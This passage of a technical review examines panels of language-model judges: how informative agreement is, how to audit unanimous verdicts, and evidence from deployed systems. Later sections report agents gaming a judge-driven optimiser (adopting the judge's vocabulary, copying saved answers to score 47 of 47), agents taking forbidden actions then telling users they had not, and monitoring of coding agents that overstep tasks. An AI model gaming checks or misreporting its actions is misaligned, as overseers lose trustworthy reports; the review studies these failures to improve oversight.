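On MedQA, the error rate rose from 13.4% when answers agreed immediately to 58.2% when they agreed only in the fourth round. Agreement at the end of the process predicted accuracy barely better than chance (AUROC 0.512), because the system keeps going until the answers match. Its prompt for later rounds also instructs the model to converge. A panel whose judges debate should therefore store the votes each judge made separately before the debate.

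First-round votes can't distinguish one unanimous answer from another, so the researchers challenged each answer with evidence against it:

1. Ask the model for search queries that might support other answers or contradict the unanimous one.
2. Retrieve documents with those queries.
3. Ask for eight new answers with the documents in view, and an instruction that allows the model to change its mind but does not require it to.
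4. Count how many of the eight keep the original answer.

Across the three easier question sets, the majority abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. Controls on MedQA suggest that the content of the documents caused these changes. The instruction alone overturned none of the 746 unanimous answers, and irrelevant documents overturned 1.0% of the wrong ones. With a neutral instruction, the counter-evidence overturned 12.0% of wrong answers and 3.6% of right ones.

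At those last rates, the neutral version would overturn about 12 of the 100 wrong unanimous answers and 23 of the 646 right ones. An overturned answer is about two and a half times as likely to be wrong as the average unanimous answer, but the test would miss about 88 of the 100 errors.

Wang and colleagues improved the test by combining the number of answers kept with a measure of whether the eight written explanations supported one another. They used labelled questions to set a threshold meant to keep the error rate below 15%, and the system declined to answer questions that scored below that threshold. It answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of those wrong, compared with 13.4% before. Nobody has shown that the method works for judges of agent output, where the counter-evidence might be a policy clause or an overlooked tool result.

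### When agreement is informative

The value of agreement depends first on how accurate the judges are. Suppose good and bad outputs are equally common, and three independent judges are each right with probability *a* on both. The odds that a unanimous verdict is right are

[a / (1 − a)]³

If three judges make independent errors and each is 90% accurate, their unanimous verdict is right 99.9% of the time. This falls to 77% if each judge is 60% accurate, and to 23% at 40%. A judge that is good on average can fall below 50% on some kinds of output, such as those that depend on a rule it misapplies. Agreement among such judges on those outputs is evidence against the verdict.

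Agreement is also better evidence of accuracy when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose 2% of outputs mislead every judge, and on the rest each judge is independently right 90% of the time. Three judges will be unanimous on 74% of outputs, and 2.9% of those verdicts will be wrong. Nine judges will be unanimous on only 40% of outputs, and 5.0% of those verdicts will be wrong. The additional judges' occasional mistakes prevent many correct unanimous verdicts, but all nine judges still agree on the outputs that mislead everyone, so a company can't assume that a unanimous verdict from a larger panel is more likely to be right.

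Judges can't work out the answers to some questions from what they see. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had models look at screenshots of two versions of a web page and predict which had won a real A/B test, in which a company shows each version to different visitors and compares the results. Panels running on two Google models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, but with the actual winners at only 0.21 and 0.18. The two panels chose the same page in all 34 tests where both were unanimous.

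Fifteen experienced practitioners did no better. They agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.53, but with the results at only −0.03, which is chance level. Dooskin suggests that people and models have learned the same folk wisdom about what makes a good page. The paper comes from Squoosh, which sells such predictions, but most of the findings count against the company's own product.

### Measuring it on a company's own outputs

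A company can find out what its own panel's agreement is worth with a few hundred labelled outputs:

1. Draw a random sample of production outputs from each vote split, and have people label them without seeing the votes.
2. Calculate the panel's accuracy for each split, keeping accepted and rejected outputs separate.
3. Calculate a confidence interval for each accuracy.
4. Multiply each split's error rate by its share of production traffic, to find where most of the errors are.

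The second step matters because judges may agree much more often on one verdict than on the other. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), three judges looked for contradictions in companies' privacy policies. They were unanimous on 83.6% of the pairs of statements in one set, but on only 12 of the 32 pairs that the majority called contradictory. If most of an agent's outputs are good, a high overall rate of agreement may likewise come almost entirely from easy approvals.

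For the interval, the Wilson formula works well even when errors are rare. If a share p of n labelled outputs are errors, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Suppose people check 200 unanimous verdicts and find 6 wrong, then check 100 split verdicts and find 30 wrong. If 90% of outputs get a unanimous verdict, there would be about 27 wrong unanimous verdicts and 30 wrong split verdicts per 1,000 outputs, so reviewing every split verdict would catch about 53% of the errors. But the 95% confidence interval for the unanimous error rate is 1.4% to 6.4%, or 12 to 58 errors per 1,000 outputs. Reviewing every split verdict could therefore catch anywhere from about 34% to 71% of the errors, even if the 30% error rate for split verdicts is exact.

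If a sample of 100 unanimous approvals contains no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, people would need to label about 300 unanimous approvals and find no errors.

The company should also compare the panel with a rule that ignores the votes. On 33 new A/B tests, Dooskin's unanimous predictions were right 75.8% of the time, while always choosing the new version of the page would have been right 93.9% of the time.

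A threshold chosen from several, such as 9–0, 8–1 and 7–2, needs to be tested on labelled outputs that weren't used to choose it. On the tests that Dooskin used for calibration, unanimous predictions had a kappa of 0.35 with the results, but on 33 new tests the kappa was −0.10. The second sample was too small to confirm or rule out the effect. Dooskin had estimated in advance that confirming it would take about 140 unanimous predictions.

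## What to do with disagreement

When judges disagree, a company can take the majority verdict or find out why they disagreed. The cause matters because a fix for one kind of disagreement can be useless for another. For example, a stronger judge can correct an arithmetic mistake but can't settle a question on which qualified people disagree.

### Why judges split

Judges can disagree because some are stricter than others. The three judges in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* checked whether AI products' answers about office documents contained particular statements. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the statements, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%. Claude and Gemini disagreed on 22.0% of the statements, and their pass rates differed by 21.8 percentage points, so in nearly every disagreement between them, Claude passed a statement that Gemini rejected.

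The three pairs of judges disagreed on 11.1%, 14.0% and 22.0% of statements. Each split vote involves two disagreeing pairs, so the panel split on half the sum of those rates, or about 23.6% of statements. Claude and Gemini were the pair that disagreed on 22.0%, so they jointly outvoted GPT-5.4 on only about 1.5%. The majority verdict therefore matched GPT-5.4's on about 98.5% of statements, although the paper argues that the three judges are not redundant.

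A company with this panel would learn little by reviewing the judges' disagreements one at a time, because most are about how strict to be. It could settle that once by using a labelled sample to see which judge comes closest to its own standard. A different judge may be closest on other tasks. In *Privacy Washing*, the Google judge found a contradiction in 6.5% of one set of statement pairs, the Anthropic judge in 13.0% and the OpenAI judge in 16.4%. Google's judge answered yes least often in both studies, which made it the strictest judge of office answers but the most lenient judge of privacy policies.

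Disagreements can also be concentrated in one badly understood category. In *Fortunate Recall*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) tested whether AI memory systems could tell a user's current circumstances from outdated ones. One judge marked each answer as correct, partial, wrong or an abstention, and six other models then regraded 100 of the answers. The majority of the six disagreed with 19 of the judge's 24 "partial" verdicts but agreed with 74 of the other 76. The judge had used "partial" for incomplete answers, but the rubric reserved it for answers that included outdated information.

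Mullick and Tüzün then had a separate judge regrade all 748 "partial" verdicts. This raised the systems' rates of correct answers by about five to seven percentage points and left their ranking unchanged. Both checks found a problem with the "partial" verdicts, but their results differed on its size. The separate judge changed only 11 of the 24 "partial" verdicts that both checks covered.

A third possibility is that the experts are divided. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 law essays from 0 to 10. On ten essays, the examiners agreed with each other as well as a panel of three leading models did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 for both groups). On the other five, which all answered one question about a company director's authority,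 the examiners' alpha fell to −0.34.

The three examiners disagreed about how to grade candidates who reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the matter, a case the grading regulation doesn't cover. Two examiners gave such answers between 6 and 8, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, three fell between the two ranges, and one came close to the stricter examiner's scores but didn't match them consistently. A panel drawn from these models would usually have agreed, so its scores would not have shown that the examiners disagreed.

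Finally, one judge may just be wrong. JudgeBench, which covers subjects such as mathematics and coding, produces many such disagreements. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, people reviewed 69 disputed JudgeBench items without knowing which judge had given which verdict. They sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with the much cheaper Jev on one.

### What to store

Looking at many split votes together can often reveal why judges disagree, which a single split rarely does. If the same judge keeps dissenting in the same direction, it is probably stricter or more lenient than the others. If the splits cluster on one label or rubric item, its wording probably needs work. If two judges make contradictory claims about a fact in the conversation, one of them is wrong. To see these patterns, a company needs to store each judge's vote and reasons with the verdict whenever a panel splits. Some tools already save most of this,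 but a few essential fields are easy to leave out.

In their July 2026 audit of judge reliability, Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds about which of two replies was better. When the smallest Qwen model debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, the final decisions were 31.7 percentage points more accurate than the first-round ones. Debates between similar judges improved accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.0 points. Yang and colleagues could not interpret the experiment because of missing fields.

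The program stored each round's verdict, but not the judges' raw replies or whether it could read them. If it couldn't read a judge's first-round reply, it recorded a vote for reply A. If it couldn't read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when its reply is readable, 60% of its first-round replies are unreadable, and A is the better reply half the time. Its measured accuracy would be 66% in the first round and 90% once all its replies were readable, a gain of 24 points even if its judgments stayed the same. Yang and colleagues can't tell how much of their result arose this way without rerunning the experiment.

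The audit ends with a list of what a report on judges should include. The list covers the number of valid and readable items, the treatment of ties and unreadable replies, and the results of swapping the order of replies and padding them. For panels, it adds the correlation between judges' errors as well as the number of judges. For debates, it adds the raw replies and every intermediate verdict.

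Teams also have to keep the graded output. Mullick and Tüzün had to leave one memory system out of their regrading because nobody had saved its answers. The exact model version matters too, but providers do not always supply it. When they don't, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) records the version as unknown, which is safer than copying the name from a settings file.

A judge's reason can contradict its vote. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, found small models that correctly described a violation and then marked the reply as compliant. A program can search for such contradictions if it has both the reason and the vote, but a search for words like "no" and "without" also flags harmless phrases such as "no unexplained acronyms".

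Here is an invented record for the bank dispute described at the start.

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Output | The agent's replies and the dispute record it filed |
| Evidence shown | Full conversation and tool log, but no log from the mailing system |
| Rubric and prompt | Rubric version 7, item 4: "Told the customer to confirm in writing and where to send it"; prompt version 12 |
| Judge A | Exact model version; reply readable; accept: "The agent asks for written confirmation" |
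| Judge B | Exact model version; reply readable; reject: "The agent gives no address" |
| Judge C | Exact model version; first reply cut off, second readable; accept: "Written confirmation is mentioned" |
| Raw responses | Full text of all four replies |
| Rule and verdict | Majority of three, with a quorum of three: accept, 2 to 1 |
| Human ruling | Reject: the conversation contains no address |

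Averaging the three votes would give 0.67, the same as any other two-to-one approval. Someone with the full record could answer at least three more questions. The first is what the judges disagreed about. Judge B looked for the address, and the other two checked only the first half of item 4. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* had the same problem with rubric statements that combined two claims, and solved it by splitting each statement in two.

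The second question is whether the verdict would have been the same under a different rule. A unanimous rule would have rejected this output, and if the program had not retried Judge C, the panel would have missed its quorum and returned no verdict. The company can check how a different rule would have changed the verdict on every stored output without calling a model again. The third question is which earlier verdicts should be reviewed. A search for outputs that passed item 4 under rubric version 7, with reasons that never mention an address, would also find cases in which all three judges made the same mistake.

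### Ways to resolve a split

A person can deal with any kind of split, but reviewing every one takes a lot of time. The office panel split on 23.6% of its statements. At that rate, a company with 10,000 outputs a week would need 118 hours a week to review the splits at three minutes each. Much of that time would go on differences in strictness between judges that the company could have settled once.

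A stronger judge is cheaper than a person and suits plain errors, but it is a poor choice for a question like the one in the Thai exam. Models of every size, developer and price tested followed the majority on that question, so one more model would probably have done the same, and the disagreement would have been treated as settled.

When judges list defects, combining their lists can work better than counting votes. In the *Reasoning Jury* experiments, Wang and colleagues had panels look for errors in models' reasoning. Keeping only the defects that most judges reported caught 38% to 63% of the real ones, depending on the panel, though it produced the smallest share of false alarms. With three runs of one model, deliberation increased the share of real defects found from 74.1% to 78.6% without adding false alarms.

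The company can also withhold a verdict. This makes sense if nothing depends on an immediate answer, but it removes difficult cases from the pass rate. Or it can report the judges' separate verdicts instead of combining them. Marks of 7, 7 and 1.5 average 5.2, which none of the Thai examiners would have given to the disputed answers, so reporting all three is more honest. A pass rate can similarly be reported as a range. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, all three judges accepted about 41% of statements and at least one accepted about 64%. The majority's figure, about 54%, doesn't show how much the pass rate depends on the rule for combining verdicts.

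Some systems escalate before any judges have disagreed. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) starts with a cheap judge and moves to a stronger one when the first judge's confidence is too low. Zhou and Lin (2026) note in *JuryProbe* that this method comes with a formal guarantee about how often its verdicts will agree with people's.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* tests a similar method, with Jev as the first judge and GPT-6 as the second. Jev's confidence is the probability it gives to its own verdict. With a threshold fixed in advance, the method escalated 31% of 1,610 new pairs of replies to GPT-6. It was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two further sets of tasks, where Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, the method escalated 74% of pairs and matched GPT-6's accuracy, but saved only a quarter of the cost. Setting the thresholds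 for those tasks took 100 labelled items each.

Jev's confidence was less reliable when the wrong reply was more elaborately written. On long prose with no reference answer, every language-model judge in the study did little better than chance but was still confident. The method also accepts Jev's confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that other judges repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors on graded scales, so checking for disagreement among a panel would have missed most of those too.

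Dussert's GovLLM, an open-source tool that monitors whether AI replies comply with regulations, escalates on disagreement instead. It calculates the variance of the judges' scores,

σ² = (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̄)²

where sⱼ is judge j's score and s̄ is the average, and refers the output to a person if the variance reaches a chosen threshold. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a variance of 0.007, and scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 have a variance of 0.087. With pass-or-fail votes from three judges, every split has a variance of 0.22, so the threshold either flags all splits or none.

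Dussert interprets high variance between judges as a sign that the regulation is unclear in that case, but leaves testing this idea to future work. Mistakes by the judges could also produce high variance. Dussert labelled 49 cases with yes-or-no questions, and the four small judges answered between 51.5% and 69.1% of the questions correctly. On one reply outside that set, one judge gave a score of 0 and another gave 1. In production, GovLLM assigns each criterion to a single judge, so several judges score the same criterion only in its testing module. A company would have to change that before it could measure disagreement on live traffic.

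### Errors that reviewers never see

Reviewing only the cases where judges disagree misses the errors they all share. To measure how much this matters, Zhou and Lin altered a number in half of a set of factual claims, then asked three small models whether each claim was true. The models first answered without sources. In the table, "checking" a claim means asking the same models again with a trusted source in the prompt.

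| Policy | Altered claims accepted | True claims accepted | Extra judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no checking | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Unanimity, no checking | 20.1% | 27.3% | 0 |
| Check splits | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Check claims at random | 21.2% | 79.2% | 454 |
| Check every claim the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check everything | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking the claims on which the judges disagreed corrected every false accept among them. The remaining false accepts (20.1%) were unanimous, and checking claims at random for a similar cost did almost as well. Checking disagreements had a clearer advantage when the researchers altered names instead of numbers, because the judges shared fewer of those errors. It reduced false accepts from 11.9% to 3.5%, while random checks reduced them to 7.4%. In both tests the source always contained the answer, but a company's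 own documents may not.

Reviewing only splits also leads a company to underestimate its panel's errors. Suppose the panel in the earlier example has three judges and, for every 10,000 outputs, makes 300 errors on the 1,000 splits and 270 on the unanimous verdicts. People reviewing the splits correct the 300, but the other 270 remain and the company doesn't know about them.

The labels from those reviews are also misleading about whether the panel is diverse enough, because they include no output that all three judges got wrong. If each judge is the dissenter equally often, the correlation between two judges' errors on the 1,000 splits is −0.36, and by the effective-votes formula the panel would seem equivalent to 10.5 independent judges. Over all 10,000 outputs, the correlation is 0.49 and the panel is equivalent to 1.5 independent judges.

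The remedy is for people to audit a random sample of unanimous verdicts as well. The number needed to estimate an error rate p to within d either way, at 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If about 3% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, estimating that rate to within two percentage points takes about 280 labels, or 40 a week for seven weeks. Estimating it to within one point takes about 1,120.

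Finding errors and estimating the panel's error rate require different samples. In this example, a reviewer finds an error in 30% of splits but only 3% of unanimous verdicts, so someone who wants to correct mistakes should read the splits. Someone who wants the most precise estimate of the overall error rate should divide the labels between the two groups in proportion to W√[e(1 − e)], where W is a group's share of the traffic and e is its error rate. This gives 0.154 for unanimous verdicts and 0.046 for splits, so about 308 of 400 labels should go to unanimous verdicts. The estimated overall error rate would then be 5.7%, plus or minus two percentage points.

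Mixing the audited outputs into the same queue as the splits keeps reviewers from guessing how the judges voted. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* describes another safeguard, fixing the pool of answers and recording the random seed before drawing the sample, so that nobody can choose convenient cases. Its planned audit uses AI judges, though, and the paper acknowledges that their verdicts would be evidence of consistency, not human confirmation. Mullick and Tüzün plan to have two people grade 100 verdicts, but will prioritize those on which the judges disagreed. The more of these the sample contains, the less it will reveal about errors the judges share.

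A company also needs to repeat the audit when its traffic changes. Zhou and Lin's method uses labelled claims to decide whether the claims a panel accepts need checking. On one set of claims, the method called for no checking, and the panel accepted about 1% of the false claims. When the researchers replaced those false claims with ones with altered numbers and kept the decision not to check, the panel accepted 42.9% of the new ones.

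### When people disagree too

Audits assume that a person's ruling is correct, which is doubtful when people disagree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines three sets of human ratings used to test judges of software. In one set, six people rated how well each of 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to code changes, explained the reason for the change. On half of the messages, the ratings were at least two points apart on a scale of 0 to 4.

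Studies often combine such ratings into one label, usually the median or the mean, and treat it as the truth. On the contested messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63 (Krippendorff's alpha), while people's agreement with one another was 0.40. This comparison favors GPT-4, because a median of six ratings is less noisy than one person's rating. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, agreement rose to 0.57, and chance could explain the remaining gap.

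Looking only at contested items also makes a judge look better than it is compared with the human raters. The items are selected because those raters disagreed, which lowers the raters' measured agreement but not that of a judge who played no part in the selection. He and colleagues showed this using three people's ratings of code summaries. They treated one person as the judge and counted a summary as contested when the other two disagreed. The person treated as the judge appeared to beat the other raters by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead under the same conditions was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

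The same effect can mislead a company that tests a new judge on cases that split its panel. On every split, at least one of the three judges is wrong, so their average accuracy there can't exceed 67%, however good they are elsewhere. A new judge that is no better overall may easily look like an improvement.

Combined labels also count a defensible minority view as an error. Suppose two of three compliance officers say a vague remark about paperwork satisfies the bank's notice rule. If the reference label is "accept", a judge that gives the third officer's answer is marked wrong. A company that picks judges by how well they match such labels will tend to drop that judge, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn. A company that stores each officer's ruling instead can report results on the disputed outputs separately and compare judges with individual officers. If the bank needs a single standard,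 whoever is responsible for the policy has to choose one and write it into the rubric.

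## Evidence from agent records and deployed systems

Companies have published very little about how well panels grade live agents. Four reports from 2026 describe judges in production systems, but only two of those systems had a panel, and only one panel graded an agent's answers to real requests. One person checked 51 of that panel's 1,121 verdicts on the agent's factual claims. Most other evidence comes from tests on agent records, which let researchers compare judges with reference labels but leave out much of what happens in production.

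### A support agent graded by three judges

In *Mind the Gap*, Masoero (2026) of Amazon describes an agent that drafts answers to support tickets for a large A/B testing service. During a 43-day pilot, the agent wrote its answers from the service's documentation, and an engineer resolved each ticket. A model then split 192 of the agent's answers into 1,121 factual claims. Three judges, none from the same family as the agent's model, compared each claim with the engineer's reply.

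| Majority verdict | Claims | Share that were unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 245 | 79% |
| Incorrect | 57 | 39% |
| Unverifiable: the engineer's reply did not address the claim | 813 | 87% |
| No majority | 6 | None |

The agent was right on 81.1% of the 302 claims that the panel could check. Engineers usually answered only what the customer had asked, so nearly three-quarters of the agent's claims could not be checked against their answers. Masoero suspects that most of these claims are correct, but the panel's verdicts cannot confirm it. The agent's accuracy over all its claims could be anywhere from about 22%, if none of the unchecked claims are correct, to about 95%, if all of them are.

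The judges' agreement was 0.73 for all claims but 0.50 for those the panel could check, as measured by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two graders. The judges were unanimous on about 923 claims, but on about 707 of these they agreed only that the engineer had not mentioned the point. They agreed least about errors. All three judges supported only about 22 of the 57 "incorrect" verdicts.

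Masoero also relabelled 51 claims without seeing the panel's verdicts. Agreement with the panel was low (a kappa of about 0.30), partly because Masoero read the claims more leniently. The sample was small and had a different mix of verdicts from the full set, so the 0.30 is not directly comparable with the judges' 0.73. Masoero treats the panel's accuracy figures as internal estimates. The panel and Masoero agreed more (0.68) when comparing 35 pairs of answers the agent wrote before and after the documentation was improved.

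A fourth judge, from the same family as the agent, graded everything separately. It marked 279 claims correct and 164 incorrect, nearly three times as many incorrect as the panel, although it might have been expected to favour the agent. The agent was right on 63% of the checkable claims by this judge's verdicts, compared with 81.1% by the panel's (95% confidence interval 76.3% to 85.1%). Changing the judge therefore moved the result much further than sampling error would.

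The fourth judge also preferred the agent's answers to the engineers' less often than the panel did. On 48 tickets the panel preferred the agent's answer and this judge did not, while the reverse happened on 4. However, it preferred the agent's newer answer more often in the before-and-after test (30 pairs against 25). Because the pilot had only one such judge, its results can't distinguish family preference from that judge's general habits.

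### A panel for database queries

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) examined a system that generates questions about a telecoms database and the SQL queries that answer them. Its output feeds a tool with about 30 daily users. A single judge, GPT-4o mini, made the final check, and nobody had compared its verdicts with people's. The judge's kappa with human labels was 0.42 on 200 randomly chosen queries and 0.04 on 234 queries chosen mainly from those it had rejected.

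In the second sample, 98 of the 148 false rejections occurred because the judge assumed that a column of income grades allowed only the codes A to D. The column also contained the valid codes "E" and "z", and the judge rejected queries for including them. Removing the preview of the query's results from the prompt raised kappa from 0.04 to 0.37, but stronger judges did much better.

| Method, on the 234 queries | Kappa with people | Share decided without a person |
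|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.631 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4o mini, rejecting only if both reject | 0.572 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.705 | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.716 | 100% |
| Majority of GPT-5.4 mini, Opus and Qwen | 0.731 | 100% |
| The same three, with split votes sent to a person | 0.788 | 89.7% |

The majority's lead over Qwen is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The 0.788 figure is higher because it excludes the queries the judges disagreed on, which are probably harder. The team now uses Qwen alone for routine work, at about 1/300 of Opus's cost per call, and the unanimous panel for high-stakes runs.

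Liu and colleagues suggest testing a judge before adding it to a panel by counting how often each judge is right when it disagrees with an existing one. GPT-5.4 mini was right in 142 of its 154 disagreements with GPT-4o mini, so GPT-4o mini contributed little except errors. GPT-5.4 mini's 19 disagreements with Qwen split 12 to 7, which suggests that each judge can correct the other. The first count is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o mini because the sample consisted mainly of queries it had rejected. Drawing the sample without regard to either judge's verdicts would avoid this bias.

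### When software ignores the verdict

The weak results in *Catching One in Five* came partly from the software around the judge. A deployed agent that takes food and drink orders was tested on simulated conversations. Across 220 of these, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. All 220 conversations passed, because the program that decided the outcome never read the judge's scores or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

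The rubric also had no category for most of the problems. It covered only customer intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations or the cart under "brand voice". Two more judges with the same rubric would have had the same three categories, and the program would have ignored them too. A builder can test for this by submitting a conversation with an obvious fault and checking that the conversation fails.

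### Optimising against a judge

Errors do more damage when a developer uses a judge's scores to improve an agent automatically. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes production systems in which one model rewrote a prompt, a judge scored the results and a program kept the better version. Most of the work was contract and compliance review. Wahi lists eleven ways the scoring failed, including these four:

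- The optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning scores, so the program recorded a default of 3 out of 5 for everything. This happened to be closer to people's scores, and the program selected the broken prompt.
- The optimiser taught an agent to use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.
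- A data-import bug marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, the judge marked it wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.
- Agents found saved answers in their working folder and scored 47 out of 47. Without access to the folder, the score was 68.1%.

Wahi did not test a panel. Judges with different preferences might have made the vocabulary trick less effective, but every judge would have received the same wrong label for the tax clauses. More judges would not have helped against copied answers either, because those matched the reference exactly.

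Wahi's remedy is to give exact checks the final say. A proposed change to the agent's prompt goes through these steps:

1. A program checks the size of the change, whether it tells the agent to use forbidden tools, and whether the output format still works. Nothing can override a rejection at this step.
2. A judge reviews whether the change expresses a general rule or merely memorises test cases.
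3. The program applies the change, reruns the tests and reverses the change if the pass rate falls.

The tests include one with a reference answer that no honest analysis would produce. An agent that passes it has probably seen the answers.

Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals over about 50 rounds of optimisation. In six of them, the judge had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six are the paper's best evidence against letting a judge decide alone. The total of 13 is less certain because it includes the placeholder rubric, which Wahi elsewhere says a human audit caught.

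For two sets of contract tasks with free-form answers, a language-model judge determines the pass rate in step 3, so that final check isn't exact either. The test sets had between 9 and 100 cases, Wahi ran each measurement once, and all the models came from one family.

An exact check can also be wrong. One of Wahi's checks required the words shared by an extracted passage and the reference passage to make up at least half of all the words in the two combined. It failed correct extractions that left out standard wording. If a panel cannot override such a check, good work will keep failing. A faulty check that passes bad work is less harmful under Wahi's rule, because the judges can still reject the work. In the bank example, a missing dispute record should therefore fail the output even if the judges approve it, while a test for particular words in the agent's reply should only prompt a review.

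### Sixteen judges on coding records

Tests on saved records allow a broader comparison of judges. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models on 2,904 records of coding agents. Each record was a real session into which a model had inserted a failure, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion. The judges knew which type of failure to look for but not where it was, and they rated its severity from 1 to 10.

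Averaging different models consistently beat averaging repeated runs of one model. Repeated runs cancel random variation, but not a model's tendency to score too high or too low. All the best groups of two or three judges drew on more than one family. These are the prices of the judges and groups that Apollo recommends:

| Judges | Price per record |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano | $0.044 |
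| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.89 |

Groups of judges did only slightly better than the best single judge. Opus 4.8's scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, and the most expensive group in the table reached 0.92 for about twice the price. The lowest average error for a single judge was 0.90 points, compared with 0.82 for the best group of three. Apollo picked the best groups using the same records it measured them on, so these gains are probably overstated.

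The correlation between judges' errors reached 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Two judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.78 provide only 1.12 effective votes. The Gemini models' errors were not as strongly correlated, so model family does not reliably predict which judges will err together.

Two of Apollo's examples show that averaging judges' scores can suppress both correct alerts and false alarms. In one, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent also ran a full production pipeline. The reference severity was 8. GPT-5.5 gave it 7, Gemini 3.1 Pro 6 and Opus 4.8 5, for an average of 6. With an alert threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 on its own would have raised an alert, but the panel would not have. In the other, an agent saved a website token that is public by design, which had a reference severity of 2. The same judges gave it 7,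 1 and 3, for an average of about 3.7, so the panel would have avoided GPT-5.5's false alarm.

The study has two main limitations. The failures were inserted, so their types and severity reflect the researchers' choices. The reference scores also came from language models, which were told about the inserted failure and reviewed each case in several stages. The researchers agreed with 99 of the 100 scores they checked by hand, but if those models make the same mistakes as the judges, the judges will look more accurate than they are. The average of several judges' scores may also resemble the reference scores for reasons unrelated to accuracy, since both combine the output of several models.

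### One judge against a majority of three

AgentAbstain is a benchmark of whether agents recognise when they should not act, for example because a request contradicts itself or a necessary tool has failed. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges with the majority view of three people on 277 agent responses. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority on 97.1% of responses, GLM-5 on 94.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 87.7%. A majority vote of the three judges agreed with it on 94.6%.

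GPT-5.4 made 8 errors and the panel made 15, so the other two judges outvoted GPT-5.4 seven more times when it was right than when it was wrong. As in the earlier results, the panel beat its average judge but not its best one.

Some of GPT-5.4's lead may come from the prompt. The researchers revised the rubric over three rounds of reading the benchmark judge's verdicts, then gave the final version to the other two models unchanged. The prompt also specified whether the agent was supposed to act, which no company knows for live traffic, so all three judges might do worse in production. GPT-5.4 did not appear to favour its own family. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 52.6%, between Haiku's 51.2% and GLM-5's 55.2%.

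The judges read only the agent's final reply. In 115 runs, an agent took an action it should have avoided and then told the user it had not. A program that searched the tool log for forbidden actions caught 98 of these runs. Additional judges, from any model family, could not have detected the action from the same reply.

### Agreement and bias on agent records

Unanimous verdicts were usually correct in *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tested five judges on 243 agent records. The judges were unanimous on 86 records, and their verdict matched the reference label on 84 of those (97.7%). With a sample this small, the true error rate of unanimous verdicts could be from about 0.6% to 8%. On the 140 records where most but not all of the judges agreed, the best single judge was right 60.7% of the time and the worst 44.3%. A company that sent every record without a unanimous verdict to a person would have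 had to review 65% of the records.

Judges agreed far more often in *SLR-Eval*, where all nine judgments matched on 85.8% of 39,698 pass-or-fail decisions. The tasks differ too much to attribute the higher agreement to that benchmark's detailed rubric alone, but the contrast shows that one panel's rate of unanimity poorly predicts another's workload.

Judges can also share large biases on agent records. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with people on 242 benchmark conversations with voice agents. In the telecoms conversations, people's average scores for safety around irreversible actions were four to six times the judges' scores. Both judges were much more generous than people about whether the agent achieved the customer's goal after mishearing something. Averaging the two judges' scores would have kept both biases.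 The two models come from the same developer. The study compares average scores, so it does not show how often both judges were wrong about the same conversation.

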